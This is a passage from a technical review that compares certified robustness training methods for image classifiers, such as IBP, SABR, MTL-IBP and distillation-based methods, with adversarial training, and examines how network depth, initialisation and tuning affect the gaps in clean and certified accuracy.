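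There is good evidence that looser bounds harm training when the optimisation problem stays similar. Jovanović and colleagues loosened IBP on purpose by widening the range entering each ReLU by ω on both sides, which keeps the bound continuous. Certified accuracy on MNIST fell from 85.4% at ω = 0.01 to 80.0% at ω = 1, 73.4% at ω = 2 and 13.4% at ω = 5. They also tested variants that are tighter at the same ω but contain jumps. The tighter bounds help until the jumps become too frequent. At ω = 2, the variant with the fewest jumps reached 78.3%, better than the continuous version, while the one with the most fell to 11.3%, about what a network would score by always answering "1".

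It is less clear that networks with tight interval bounds have to be inaccurate. The sign condition is severe, but it applies to linear networks with exact bounds. Baader and colleagues proved in 2020, in a theorem cited by Jovanović and colleagues, that ReLU networks certifiable with IBP can approximate any continuous function as closely as desired. So suitable weights exist in some network, but gradient descent may not find them, and a network of ordinary size may not be large enough.

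Only part of the lost accuracy comes from the bound, because training for robustness lowers clean accuracy even without one. On the four-layer network, raising ε from 2/255 to 8/255 lowered clean accuracy by 11.9 points with PGD training, which uses no bound, and by 20.8 points with IBP. The gap in clean accuracy between the two methods grew from 18.2 to 27.1 points.

Part of that gap seems avoidable. De Palma trains certifiable networks to match the internal features of an adversarially trained network with the same architecture, while keeping a certified training loss. This significantly improved the trade-off between clean and certified accuracy for several leading methods, and the new networks had much higher certified accuracy than the adversarially trained ones. Training with the certified loss alone had therefore produced worse weights than the architecture allowed, even among networks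 that a verifier can certify.

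## The accuracy gap on a network of fixed depth

Some of the apparent accuracy loss from certified training comes from the certificate rather than the network. At ε = 0.1, Wong and Kolter's certifiably trained MNIST network has 4.11% error under PGD and a proved upper bound of 5.82%, a certificate slack of 1.71 points. Its clean error is 1.80%, against 1.07% for an ordinarily trained network of the same architecture, so certified training raises clean error by 0.73 points here.

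On harder data, the loss of clean accuracy can be larger than the slack in the bound. Wong and Kolter used the same architecture and radius on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing. PGD caused 31.63% error and the proved upper bound was 34.53%, a slack of 2.90 points. Clean error, however, rose from 9.36% with ordinary training to 21.73%. A better verifier could remove the slack but not recover the roughly 12 points of lost clean accuracy.

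### A matched comparison from 2023

The clean gap should be measured against adversarial training rather than ordinary training, because adversarial training also lowers clean accuracy. De Bartolomeis and colleagues made the first systematic comparison of certified and adversarial training. For each dataset, they trained one architecture adversarially with ten steps of adaptive PGD, and again with each of four certified methods, which were the fixed-slope dual, IBP, CROWN-IBP and FAST-IBP (IBP with a shorter training schedule). They then used AutoAttack to measure the error of every network.

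The networks have the same depth but differ in other details. FAST-IBP adds batch normalisation at each layer. On CIFAR-10, the number of passes through the data ranged from 60 for the fixed-slope dual to 2,000 for IBP. The fixed-slope dual took too much computation for Tiny ImageNet.

Even the best certified method usually did worse than adversarial training. The gap in clean accuracy reached 25 points on CIFAR-10 and 35 on Tiny ImageNet, and the gap in robust accuracy reached 15 and 20 points. These are the largest gaps across two kinds of perturbation, and both CIFAR-10 figures come from ℓ2 perturbations of radius 36/255. The ℓ∞ results on CIFAR-10 are rather different. The table compares adversarial training with the certified method that had the highest accuracy under attack.

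| ε (ℓ∞) | Best certified method | Clean gap | Robust gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | Fixed-slope dual | 17 points | 4.9 points |
| 4/255 | FAST-IBP | 26 points | 7.9 points |
| 8/255 | CROWN-IBP | 30 points | −2.5 points |

The clean gap keeps growing with the radius, while the robust gap grows and then changes sign. This reversal is much stronger on MNIST with ℓ∞ perturbations, where FAST-IBP had lower error under attack than adversarial training at every radius tested. FAST-IBP's error was 1.7% against 2.1% at ε = 0.1, and 10.4% against 32.1% at ε = 0.4. Adversarial training still had lower clean error at ε = 0.4, with 0.8% against 2.4%.

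### Radius, shape and class separation

To find out what widens the gap, De Bartolomeis and colleagues varied three properties of the problem and compared adversarial training with the fixed-slope dual each time. They used CIFAR-10 and an artificial ten-dimensional dataset of two concentric spheres, one for each class. The network for the artificial dataset has one hidden layer of 100 units.

Their results show the effect of the radius most clearly with ℓ2 perturbations. On CIFAR-10, the robust gap rose from 1.6 points at 9/255 to 7.0 at 18/255, 14.9 at 36/255 and 24.4 at 72/255. With ℓ∞ perturbations, the robust gap did not rise steadily even for this one method. It was 4.9 points at 2/255, 10.3 at 4/255 and 7.7 at 8/255.

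The shape of the allowed region matters because some directions lead to the decision boundary faster than others. Let $s$ be the unit vector along the shortest path from an input to the boundary of the best possible robust classifier. The alignment of a perturbation set $\mathcal B$ is the average, over the data, of

$$\sup_{\delta\in\mathcal B}\frac{s^\top\delta}{\|\delta\|_2}$$

which is 1 if the set includes a step straight towards the boundary. To change the alignment without changing ε, they picked $k$ random directions at right angles to each other and let the attacker move up to ε along any one of them. Adding directions gives the attacker a better chance of finding one that points towards the boundary. In the dual bound, only the pixel term changes, from $\varepsilon\|\hat\nu_1\|_1$ to $\varepsilon\max_j|\hat\nu_1^\top\delta_j|$, where $\delta_1,\dots,\delta_k$ are the directions.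 An attacker can search each line almost exhaustively, so attack error hardly enters this comparison. With the most directions, the clean and robust gaps reached 25 and 45 points on the spheres, and 15 and 5 points on CIFAR-10.

The last property is the smallest distance between inputs from different classes, which De Bartolomeis and colleagues call the margin (not to be confused with a difference between logits). This distance is fixed for a set of photographs, so they varied it only on the spheres. Bringing the spheres closer together widened the clean gap to as much as 30 points and the robust gap to 35.

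A larger radius, better alignment and closer classes all increased the number of unstable neurons during training. The proposed explanation is that each change makes a robust decision boundary more intricate, so a ReLU network needs more linear pieces to represent it, and more training inputs lie near a point where a unit switches on or off. Unstable neurons loosen the bound, and the loose bound restricts the network. The evidence for this explanation is correlational, because nobody can change the number of unstable neurons while holding everything else fixed. The sphere experiments do establish that a large gap can arise with only one hidden layer.

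### Mixing the attack with the bound

All the certified methods in that comparison compute bounds over the whole allowed region. Most newer methods rely less on the bound and combine it with an adversarial attack. They still compute the bound with IBP because IBP is easier to optimise than tighter relaxations.

SABR, which Müller, Eckert and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Certified Training*, applies IBP to a small box around an attack point:

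1. Run PGD in the full box of radius ε to find a damaging input.
2. Choose a smaller radius λε, with λ between 0 and 1.
3. Move the damaging input towards $x$ just far enough for a box of that radius to fit inside the full one.
4. Pass the small box through the network with IBP and compute the loss from the resulting bounds.

The two-input network used earlier, with margin $2.5-\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2)-\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2)$, shows the effect of λ. Started at (0.3, 0.1), PGD reaches (1, 0.1), where the margin is 0.5. With λ = 0.1, the small box is centred at (0.9, 0.1). Its upper bounds on the two hidden units are 1.2 and 1.0, so the margin bound is 2.5 − 2.2 = 0.3. For any λ, the margin bound is $0.5-2\lambda$, which falls from the attack's margin of 0.5 at λ = 0 to the full IBP bound of −1.5 at λ = 1.

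In a larger network, shrinking the box can help more than proportionally. Müller and colleagues prove that if the centres of the intervals entering a ReLU layer tend to be negative, the average output radius grows faster than the input radius. For example, a unit with centre −1 always outputs 0 if the radius is 0.5, but can output anything from 0 to 1 if the radius is 2. In trained networks, negative centres are more common than positive ones.

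*TAPS* (2023) splits the network in two and keeps the full input box. IBP carries the box through the first layers, and PGD then searches the resulting box of intermediate values for the highest loss the remaining layers can produce. IBP overstates the range of these values and PGD may understate the loss, so the two errors partly cancel. Training both parts together requires a rule, called the gradient connector, for passing gradients from the PGD search back to the interval bounds. A variant called STAPS starts from SABR's small box instead.

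The simplest mixture is MTL-IBP, from *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations* (2023). It is a weighted average of the two losses:

$$L_\alpha = (1-\alpha)\,L(f_\theta(x_{\text{adv}}),y)+\alpha\,\overline L_{\text{IBP}}(x,y)$$

Setting α = 0 gives adversarial training and α = 1 gives IBP. A loss is called expressive if it moves continuously from one to the other as α increases and always stays between them. CC-IBP, from the same paper, averages the margins before computing the loss. With cross-entropy, its loss is never higher than that of MTL-IBP at the same α. In the two-input example, CC-IBP uses a margin of $0.5-2\alpha$, the same as SABR with λ = α.

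The next table gives the training losses for this example with λ and α both at 0.1. The true worst-case loss is 0.47. In the last column, PGD starts at (−0.6, 0.1), where both hidden units are off.

| Objective | PGD reaches the worst case | PGD gets stuck |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 0.47 | 0.08 |
| SABR | 0.55 | 0.08 |
| CC-IBP | 0.55 | 0.12 |
| MTL-IBP | 0.60 | 0.24 |
| IBP | 1.70 | 1.70 |

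If the attack always found the worst input, all of these objectives would be upper bounds on the worst-case loss. An average of the true worst-case loss and a higher value cannot be below the true loss, and SABR's small box would contain the worst input. But PGD is not guaranteed to find that input, and when it fails, only IBP stays above 0.47. Some versions also give up the upper bound on purpose. For CIFAR-10 at 2/255, SABR shrinks every ReLU's output interval towards zero, which can put the loss below the true value even if the attack is perfect.

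### Branch-and-bound verification

After training, the verifier proves the guarantee using only the final weights, an image and a radius, so the proof is valid however the network was trained. But training affects how often the verifier succeeds.

The leading verifiers use branch and bound:

1. Compute a lower bound on the margin over the whole box, using a linear relaxation. If it is positive for every rival class, the image is certified.
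2. Otherwise choose an unstable unit and split the problem into two cases, one with the unit on and one with it off. The unit is linear in each case and needs no relaxation.
3. Bound each case separately. Set aside those with a positive bound and split the others again.
4. Stop when no cases remain, when an attack finds a misclassified input, or when time runs out.

In the two-input example, the linear program gives a lower bound of −0.5 on the margin, so it fails to certify the input. The verifier then splits on the first hidden unit. If that unit is off, the margin is $2.5-\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2)$, which is at least 0.5. If it is on, the bound is still −0.5, so the verifier splits on the second unit. The margin is then $2.5-2x_1$ with both units on and $2.5-x_1-x_2$ with only the first one on, and both are at least 0.5. The three cases cover the whole box, so the input is robust.

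With $n$ unstable units there can be up to $2^n$ cases, or more than a thousand trillion for 50 units. The method therefore depends on bounds that settle many cases at once and on training that leaves few units unstable. On adversarially trained networks it usually runs out of time. In *CTBENCH*, a benchmark of certified training methods, Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2024) allowed 1,000 seconds per image and certified none of the first ten images for any adversarially trained network. De Palma allowed up to 600 seconds and tried 500 images per network. The verifier certified 1.2% of them on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 and none at 8/255, but 17.4% on Tiny ImageNet at 1/255. These figures are low mostly because proofs were left unfinished. The same CIFAR-10 network withstood AutoAttack on 73.3% of images at 2/255, but it is unknown how many of those are truly safe.

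### Learning from an adversarially trained network

The two most recent methods gain more from adversarial training by using distillation, which trains one network (the student) to imitate another (the teacher). In both methods, the teacher is an adversarially trained network with the same architecture as the student.

In CC-DIST, De Palma's feature-matching method, the features are the values that enter the last linear layer. Let $h^t_i$ be the teacher's value for feature $i$ on the clean image. For the student, CC-DIST forms an interval from $\underline h_i$ to $\overline h_i$ by averaging the feature's value at the attacked input with its IBP bounds, using the same weight α as CC-IBP. The training loss is

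$$L_{\text{CC-IBP}}+\beta\sum_i\max\big\{(\underline h_i-h^t_i)^2,\;(\overline h_i-h^t_i)^2\big\}$$

so the penalty for each feature depends on whichever end of the interval is further from the teacher's value.

Adding distillation to CC-IBP raised clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 from 79.8% to 81.6%, and certified accuracy from 63.5% to 64.4%, averaged over six runs. On Tiny ImageNet, clean accuracy rose by 2.6 points and certified accuracy by 1.2. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, clean accuracy rose by one point and the change in certified accuracy was within the noise. The teacher has to be robust, since distilling from ordinarily trained networks gave worse results.

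AD-CERT, which Melis and colleagues published in June 2026, imitates the teacher's class probabilities and keeps the teacher out of the bound altogether:

$$(1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{KL}\big(P_t(x)\,\|\,P_s(x_{\text{adv}})\big)+\alpha\,\overline L_{\text{IBP}}(x,y)$$

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Here it compares the teacher's probabilities on the clean image, $P_t(x)$, with the student's on the attacked image, $P_s(x_{\text{adv}})$. For a fixed attacked image, this term has the same gradient as the adversarial training loss with the teacher's probabilities in place of the true label.

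Matching the teacher's probabilities gives the student a finite target. If the teacher assigns 80% to one class and 20% to another, the best difference between the student's two logits is ln 4, or about 1.39. With the true label, the loss keeps falling as the difference grows, so no finite difference minimizes it. The KL term is not a lower bound on the worst-case loss either, because it measures agreement with the teacher, not the label.

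The weight on the IBP loss, α, is typically small. On Tiny ImageNet, Melis and colleagues varied α between 0.0005 and 0.05. Clean and attack accuracy rose as α fell. Certified accuracy also rose at first, then dropped sharply as the network became too hard to verify.

### Current results on one architecture

Most of this work now uses the same seven-layer convolutional network, CNN7, so comparisons across papers at least hold depth fixed. Each cell in the table gives clean, attack and certified accuracy in percent. The rows for PGD, IBP and MTL-IBP come from CTBENCH by Mao and colleagues. The retuned MTL-IBP results come from Kaulen and colleagues, who did not report attack accuracy for them. The CC-DIST figures are De Palma's averages over six runs, and the AD-CERT figures are from Melis and colleagues.

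| Training | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD (adversarial) | 88.7 / 72.4 / ≈0 | 78.7 / 35.9 / ≈0 | 46.8 / 33.2 / ≈0 |
| IBP | 67.5 / 56.1 / 56.0 | 48.5 / 35.5 / 35.3 | 26.8 / 19.8 / 19.8 |
| MTL-IBP | 78.8 / 67.7 / 64.4 | 54.3 / 36.0 / 35.4 | 36.0 / 28.5 / 27.7 |
| MTL-IBP, retuned | 79.9 / – / 64.5 | 54.2 / – / 35.3 | 39.8 / – / 30.7 |
| CC-DIST | 81.6 / 70.6 / 64.4 | 55.2 / 36.4 / 35.1 | 43.9 / 32.3 / 27.6 |
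| AD-CERT | 79.2 / 68.4 / 65.1 | 53.7 / 36.7 / 35.8 | 40.1 / 31.1 / 28.2 |

Apart from SortNet, AD-CERT has the highest certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at both radii. SortNet does better at 8/255, with 40.4% certified and 54.8% clean accuracy, but it is a different kind of network with a built-in limit on how fast its outputs can change. Retuned MTL-IBP has the highest certified accuracy on Tiny ImageNet.

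The clean gap has shrunk a lot at small radii. With IBP it is 21 points on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 and 20 on Tiny ImageNet. With CC-DIST, the clean gap between a student and its own teacher is 6.7 points on CIFAR-10 and 3.4 on Tiny ImageNet, and the robust gap is 2.6 and 1.9 points. On a harder task, ImageNet photographs reduced to 64 by 64 pixels, the clean gap is 12.1 points and the robust gap is 7.5.

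Progress at 8/255 has been much slower. The clean accuracy gap is 30 points for IBP, and still 23 for CC-DIST and 20 for AD-CERT when each student is compared with its teacher. Certified accuracy at this radius has risen only from 35.3% with IBP to 35.8% with AD-CERT.

Some of the improvement at small radii comes with a larger gap between attack and certified accuracy. IBP's two accuracies differ by 0.2 points or less in all three settings, while CC-DIST's differ by 6.2 points on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 and 4.7 on Tiny ImageNet. CC-DIST's networks are therefore closer to adversarially trained ones, both more accurate and harder to verify.

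### How tuning distorts the gap

Each row of the table shows only one of a method's possible trade-offs between clean and certified accuracy. Kaulen and colleagues instead compare each method's Pareto front, the set of results for which neither accuracy can improve without a loss in the other. For each method and benchmark, they used an automated search to try 300 combinations of settings. They guided the search with fast, incomplete verifiers, then checked the most promising networks with a branch-and-bound verifier.

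In CTBENCH, SABR reached 30.6% clean and 21.0% certified accuracy on Tiny ImageNet. With the new settings, the same method on the same architecture reached 42.1% and 27.4%. This reduced its clean accuracy gap to the PGD-trained network in the table from 16.2 to 4.7 points. Any change in the gap with depth would have to be large to stand out against the effect of the settings.

Poor tuning of older methods also makes newer ones look better. In the original papers, MTL-IBP's certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 is 10.4 points above IBP's. In CTBENCH, where Mao and colleagues tuned both, the difference is 8.4 points. At 8/255, Kaulen and colleagues found that IBP, CROWN-IBP, SABR and MTL-IBP all contribute to the combined Pareto front and differ only modestly.

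The comparison between the two distillation methods has the same weakness. Melis and colleagues used the same teacher for both, along with the settings they had chosen for AD-CERT. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, they certified 65.2% of images with AD-CERT and 59.8% with CC-DIST. But CC-DIST averaged 64.4% in De Palma's own experiments, so most of the 5.4-point difference probably comes from the settings and the teacher.

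The published figures are also somewhat optimistic, because researchers commonly tune on the test set. When Kaulen and colleagues tuned on held-out training images instead, every method's front on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 got worse. They also found that accuracies vary across random seeds with a standard deviation of up to 0.5 points. AD-CERT's lead over retuned MTL-IBP at this radius is 0.5 points, which is too small to rank the two methods. Verification time matters less, since cutting the limit from 1,000 to 100 seconds per image left the CIFAR-10 fronts unchanged.

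Their search covered only certified training, although the adversarially trained network affects the gap just as much. Three CNN7 networks trained with PGD at 8/255 on CIFAR-10 have quite different accuracies. CTBENCH's network has 78.7% clean and 35.9% attack accuracy, De Palma's teacher has 78.2% and 41.6%, and the teacher that Melis and colleagues compare with AD-CERT has 73.6% and 42.0%. MTL-IBP has an attack accuracy of 36.0%, so its robust gap is about zero against CTBENCH's network and about six points against either teacher.

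This casts some doubt on the cases where certified training appears more robust. On MNIST at ε = 0.3, the best certified method in CTBENCH, TAPS, has 94.7% accuracy under attack, against 93.8% for PGD training. But EDAC, a stronger form of adversarial training, reaches 95.0%. However, *On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness* (De Palma, Durand and colleagues, 2024) found that plain IBP beat ten-step PGD training under attack at large radii on CIFAR-10, using shallower networks and longer training.

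## Depth under certified training

The CNN7 results all use the same number of layers. A few groups have varied the depth while training on an upper bound, and one of the earliest experiments found that deeper networks did better, even though the bound loosens with depth. None of these groups also trained a network adversarially at each depth, so their results cover only the certified side of the accuracy gap.

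### Small networks trained on the dual bound

Wong and colleagues varied depth and width separately on MNIST at ε = 0.1. Their Deep(k) networks have k convolutional layers with 8 filters each, followed by k with 16 filters each. Their Wide(k) networks have two convolutional layers, with 4k and 8k filters, followed by a fully connected layer of 128k units. Training ran for 60 epochs, with ε rising from 0.01 to 0.1 over the first 20. They computed the certified errors with the same fixed-slope dual bound they used for the training loss.

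| Network | Filters per convolutional layer | Certified error | Clean error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep(1) | 8, 16 | 5.28% | 1.78% |
| Deep(2) | 8, 8, 16, 16 | 4.37% | 1.28% |
| Deep(3) | 8, 8, 8, 16, 16, 16 | 4.20% | 1.15% |
| Wide(1) | 4, 8 | 6.51% | 2.27% |
| Wide(2) | 8, 16 | 5.46% | 1.55% |
| Wide(4) | 16, 32 | 4.94% | 1.33% |
| Wide(8) | 32, 64 | 4.79% | 1.32% |
| Wide(16) | 64, 128 | 5.27% | 1.36% |

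Both errors fell each time the network got deeper. Any looseness in the bound raises the certified error, so if the extra layers loosened the bound, they must have improved the classifier by more than enough to compensate. Most of the gain came from the first increase in depth. Deep(3) certified only 17 more of the 10,000 test images than Deep(2), a gap that a different random initialization could easily reverse.

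Deep(1) and Wide(2) have the same numbers of filters, so the two series start from roughly the same point. From there, doubling the width lowered certified error on this task by 0.52 points, and doubling the number of convolutional layers lowered it by 0.91. Adding depth also took fewer extra weights, since the new layers add only a few thousand, whereas doubling every width roughly quadruples the weights between hidden layers.

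Wong and colleagues attribute the worse result for Wide(16) to overfitting. But they report no training errors for these networks, so a looser bound could also be the cause.

The setting favours added layers because the radius is small and Deep(1) probably lacked capacity. Its clean error is well above the 1.07% that Wong and Kolter obtained with ordinary training on a similarly small network.

### Larger networks and larger radii

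On CIFAR-10, Wong and colleagues' large plain network beat their small one at 2/255 but did worse at 8/255. The table adds their residual network. Each cell in the last two columns gives certified error, then clean error.

| Network | Hidden layers | Hidden units | Parameters | ε = 2/255 | ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 2 convolutional, 1 fully connected | 6,244 | 0.21 million | 52.75% / 38.91% | 79.25% / 72.24% |
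| Large | 4 convolutional, 2 fully connected | 62,464 | 2.47 million | 46.59% / 31.28% | 83.43% / 80.56% |
| Residual | 4 residual blocks | 107,496 | 4.21 million | 46.11% / 31.72% | 78.22% / 71.33% |

At 8/255, the large plain network's clean error is not far below the 90% expected from random guessing. The ranking of the two plain networks also reverses on MNIST. The large one has the lower certified error at ε = 0.1 (3.67% against 4.99%) but the higher one at ε = 0.3 (45.66% against 43.10%), although its clean error there is still lower (12.61% against 14.87%). Wong and colleagues ran no attacks on these networks, so the large one may be less robust at ε = 0.3 or just harder to certify.

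The result at 8/255 does not show that depth raises certified error, because the large network also has twice as many filters per layer and about five times as many units in each fully connected layer. The residual network has the lowest certified error, even though it has the most hidden units and, if its blocks have the usual two convolutional layers each, the most layers. Its shortcuts may have made the bound easier to optimise. All three networks also used the same learning rate and schedule, which may have suited the large plain network poorly.

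At 8/255, cascades lower certified error to 71.71% for the small network, 79.24% for the large one and 70.95% for the residual one, but do not change their ranking by certified error.

### Why deep certified training is hard to start

The large plain network may have failed because it was hard to optimise. In an untrained network, interval bounds can widen so much from layer to layer that the first gradients are of little use. This problem is well understood, and *Fast Certified Robust Training with Short Warmup* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2021) calculates how fast the bounds widen.

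Let each unit in layer $i$ have $n_i$ inputs, and let $g_i$ be the average width of the intervals entering that layer's ReLUs, divided by the same average one layer earlier. Interval arithmetic adds up the input widths, each multiplied by the size of its weight, so the linear layer multiplies the average width by $n_i\,\mathbb E|W_i|$. The ReLU before it halves the average width. To see why, note that random weights are as likely to produce the interval $[c-r,\,c+r]$ as its mirror image $[-c-r,\,-c+r]$. Before the ReLU the two widths add up to $4r$, and afterwards they always add up to $2r$. The growth per layer is therefore

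$$g_i=\tfrac12\,n_i\,\mathbb E|W_i|$$

The table gives this factor for three weight initialisation methods, at the numbers of inputs found in CNN7. Xavier and Kaiming initialisation are standard for ordinary training.

| Initialisation | 27 inputs | 576 inputs | 1,152 inputs | 32,768 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xavier (uniform) | 1.30 | 6.00 | 8.48 | 45.25 |
| Kaiming (uniform) | 3.20 | 14.70 | 20.77 | 110.85 |
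| IBP initialisation | 1.01 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The Xavier factors multiply to about 150,000 over the six hidden layers of CNN7. The Kaiming factors are √3 times as large in each layer, or 27 times as large overall. After full training on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, starting from Xavier weights still gave plain IBP a lower certified error (67.01%) than starting from Kaiming weights (68.07%).

Shi and colleagues' IBP initialisation draws the weights from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sqrt{2\pi}/n_i$, which makes the growth factor exactly 1. The drawback is that the network's ordinary signals now shrink. Their standard deviation changes by a factor of $\sqrt{n_i/2}$ times that of the weights, so at 576 inputs it falls about 13.5-fold in every layer. Dividing one factor by the other gives

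$$\frac{\text{growth of the interval}}{\text{growth of the signal}}=\sqrt{\frac{n_i}{\pi}}$$

whatever the size of the weights. Rescaling can keep either the intervals or the signals at a steady size, but the intervals still widen relative to the signals they enclose. This is the same limit that Mao and colleagues found for τ.

The interval at the end of a residual block is the sum of the block's interval and the shortcut's, so the width doubles at each block even with IBP initialisation. Shi and colleagues suggest halving the weights that follow each shortcut.

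The older remedy is to increase ε gradually, which keeps the intervals small until training has tightened the bounds. Shi and colleagues describe this as a slow search for a better initialisation. Gowal and colleagues' IBP results on CIFAR-10 took 3,200 passes through the data. Xu and colleagues' faster version of CROWN-IBP, published in 2020, took 2,000 passes, including 900 for the gradual increase in ε. Alsubaihi and colleagues also attribute IBP's complicated training procedure to its loose bounds for large and deep networks.

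A second problem is that units switch off as training proceeds. IBP is exact for a unit that is always off, so switching units off is an easy way to tighten the bound. In a CNN7 without batch normalisation, 90.6% of the units ended up always off and only 7.4% always on. A unit that is off for every input contributes nothing and passes back no gradient. Deep networks are more vulnerable because a signal must pass through a working unit in every layer.

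Batch normalisation counteracts it by centring each layer's values near zero. With normalisation after every hidden layer, the share of units that were always off fell to 75.9%, and the share that were always on rose to 21.3%. Wong and colleagues had found that this centring loosens the fixed-slope dual bound, so whether batch normalisation helps depends on the bound used.

Shi and colleagues also add two penalties while ε is rising. One applies when a layer's average interval is more than twice as wide as the input's. The other applies when the always-off units outweigh the always-on ones, or the reverse. The next table shows what each change contributed when CNN7 was trained on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255 for 160 epochs.

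| Version of IBP training | Clean error | Certified error |
|---|---|---|
| No batch normalisation | 57.08% | 69.43% |
| Normalisation after convolutional layers only | 57.21% | 69.21% |
| Normalisation after every hidden layer | 53.80% | 67.01% |
| The same, with IBP initialisation | 54.59% | 67.63% |
| The same, with the penalties but not the initialisation | 52.45% | 66.34% |
| All three changes | 51.72% | 65.58% |

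The initialisation alone did not help. Shi and colleagues suggest that the shrunken signals hamper the early stage, when ε is small and training is close to ordinary training. Batch normalisation also undoes some of the initialisation's effect by stretching both the signals and the intervals. Combined with the penalties, however, the initialisation lowered certified error by a further 0.8 points. The final certified error is about a point lower than the 66.62% that Xu and colleagues needed 2,000 passes to reach.

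All of these comparisons use seven-layer networks. The only result on a deeper network is for a ResNeXt, a type of residual network, on Tiny ImageNet. The intervals grow faster in that network, and IBP initialisation lowered its certified error on the training set, especially early in training. CROWN-IBP improved with batch normalisation but not significantly with the other two changes, probably because its bounds are already tighter.

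### From 3 to 13 layers with IBP

Mao and colleagues tested the widest range of depths, training convolutional networks of 3 to 13 layers on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 with IBP. Certified accuracy rose and tightness τ dropped quickly up to seven layers, and both trends reversed in deeper networks.

These are accuracies on the training set, certified with IBP itself. Mao and colleagues chose this measure to see how well each network could fit the data under the bound, and it rules out overfitting as the cause of the decline. But it does not show how many unseen images a 13-layer network would classify correctly, or how many of them a branch-and-bound verifier could certify.

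A 13-layer network could match the certified accuracy of the best seven-layer network by using the same weights and having the extra layers copy their input, provided those layers are wide enough to copy every value. Every value that leaves a ReLU is zero or positive, so a layer that copies its input changes neither the outputs nor the intervals. Gradient descent evidently did not find such weights when training the deeper networks.

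Mao and colleagues attribute the peak to regularisation. Each extra layer makes the initial bounds much looser, so training has to push the weights harder towards the restrictive sign patterns that keep intervals tight. Past seven layers, on this account, the harm from this restriction outweighs the benefit of the extra capacity. The rise in τ fits this explanation, but the only evidence is that two curves turn at the same depth, for one method, one dataset and one radius.

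Extra width had a different effect. Mao and colleagues varied the width of CNN7 from half to 16 times the standard. As width grew, certified accuracy on the training set kept rising by smaller amounts, while τ declined gradually. They also trained wider networks with IBP, SABR and IBP-R on three datasets and measured them on test images. Doubling or quadrupling the standard width raised certified accuracy in 10 of 11 comparisons, by between 0.09 and 1.16 points. The exception was IBP on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, where it fell from 34.17% to 33.98%. Most of these gains are no larger than the variation between random seeds, so the consistency of the gains is better evidence than the size of any single one.

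Width helps partly because interval bounds loosen when they pass through narrow layers. Suppose the data vary in only $k$ directions, although each input has many more dimensions. A linear layer with $k$ units can then encode every input so that the next layer recovers it exactly. But Mao and colleagues prove that, with randomly oriented directions and a very large input dimension, IBP widens a box around the input by a factor of about $2k/\pi$ on average, while the smallest box containing every possible output is wider only by about $\sqrt{2k/\pi}$. For $k = 100$, these factors are 64 and 8. A layer as wide as the input can avoid this widening by copying the input.

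Adding depth at a fixed parameter count makes the layers narrower, so an IBP-trained network could lose accuracy from the reduced width as well as from the added depth. Mao and colleagues' theory does not imply the same loss for a bound that keeps the links between layers, such as the fixed-slope dual.

### The seven-layer convention

CNN7 has five convolutional layers with 64, 64, 128, 128 and 128 filters, a fully connected layer of 512 units and an output layer. Kaulen and colleagues call the version from Shi and colleagues the de facto standard for evaluating certified training. Mao and colleagues note that their peak at seven layers agrees with CNN7's popularity. However, researchers have spent years adjusting schedules and penalties to suit CNN7, so a deeper network trained with the same settings starts at a disadvantage, which weakens the agreement as evidence that seven layers is the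 best depth.

Shi and colleagues compared CNN7 with two residual architectures on test images. Their Wide-ResNet has three blocks, and their ResNeXt has three on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and six on Tiny ImageNet. If each block has the usual two or three layers, both are somewhat deeper than CNN7. The table gives certified error with all of Shi and colleagues' changes.

| Dataset and radius | CNN7 | Wide-ResNet | ResNeXt |
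|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.4 | 11.03% | 11.76% | 13.43% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 65.58% | 65.91% | 66.91% |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | 82.36% | 82.75% | 85.78% |

CNN7 has the lowest error in every row. On CIFAR-10, Wide-ResNet comes second and ResNeXt third under both plain IBP (67.01%, 67.45% and 68.28%) and CROWN-IBP (69.67%, 70.07% and 71.26%). Wide-ResNet's extra layers seem to have raised the error only slightly, although each pass through CIFAR-10 took about twice as long. ResNeXt does clearly worse, but its blocks contain narrow layers, especially on Tiny ImageNet. Interval propagation works poorly through such layers, so their narrowness is at least as likely a cause as depth.

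In a more recent comparison, Kaulen and colleagues varied the depth of the plain network on CIFAR-10 at 2/255. They tuned CNN5, CNN9 and three widths of CNN7 separately, which removes the advantage that inherited settings would give the seven-layer networks. They certified test images with a branch-and-bound verifier and, for each training method, combined the results into one Pareto front of clean and certified accuracy.

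The wide CNN7 performed very well across the whole range. The standard CNN7 accounted for more than half of the SABR front, three networks on the MTL-IBP front and one on the IBP front. One CNN5 appeared on the MTL-IBP front and another on the CROWN-IBP front. Kaulen and colleagues mention no CNN9 on any front. They call the experiment preliminary and gave the verifier only 300 seconds per image, which may favour smaller networks.

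Depth therefore does not always degrade certified training. Up to about seven layers, added depth mostly helped, with the dual bound at small radii on MNIST and with IBP on CIFAR-10. Beyond seven layers, the evidence for a decline is strongest for plain networks trained with IBP at 2/255. Even for these networks, the drop is clearest on training images, and Kaulen and colleagues' comparison on test images stops at nine layers.

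## Depth under adversarial training, and the gap that results

Adversarial training doesn't compute bounds, so it has none for extra layers to loosen. Researchers have adversarially trained networks with hundreds of layers, and most have found that depth helps a little.

### From 28 layers to 638

Xie and Yuille (2019), in *Intriguing properties of adversarial training at scale*, tested the deepest networks. They trained residual networks on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, using 30 PGD steps at a radius of 16/255, and tested them with 2,000 steps. Increasing depth from 152 to 338 layers raised attack accuracy by 2.4 points, but raised the accuracy of ordinarily trained networks by only 0.5 points. Ordinarily trained networks stopped improving at around 200 layers, while attack accuracy was still rising at 638. The clean accuracy of the adversarially trained networks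 also rose, from 62.6% at 152 layers to 68.7% at 638.

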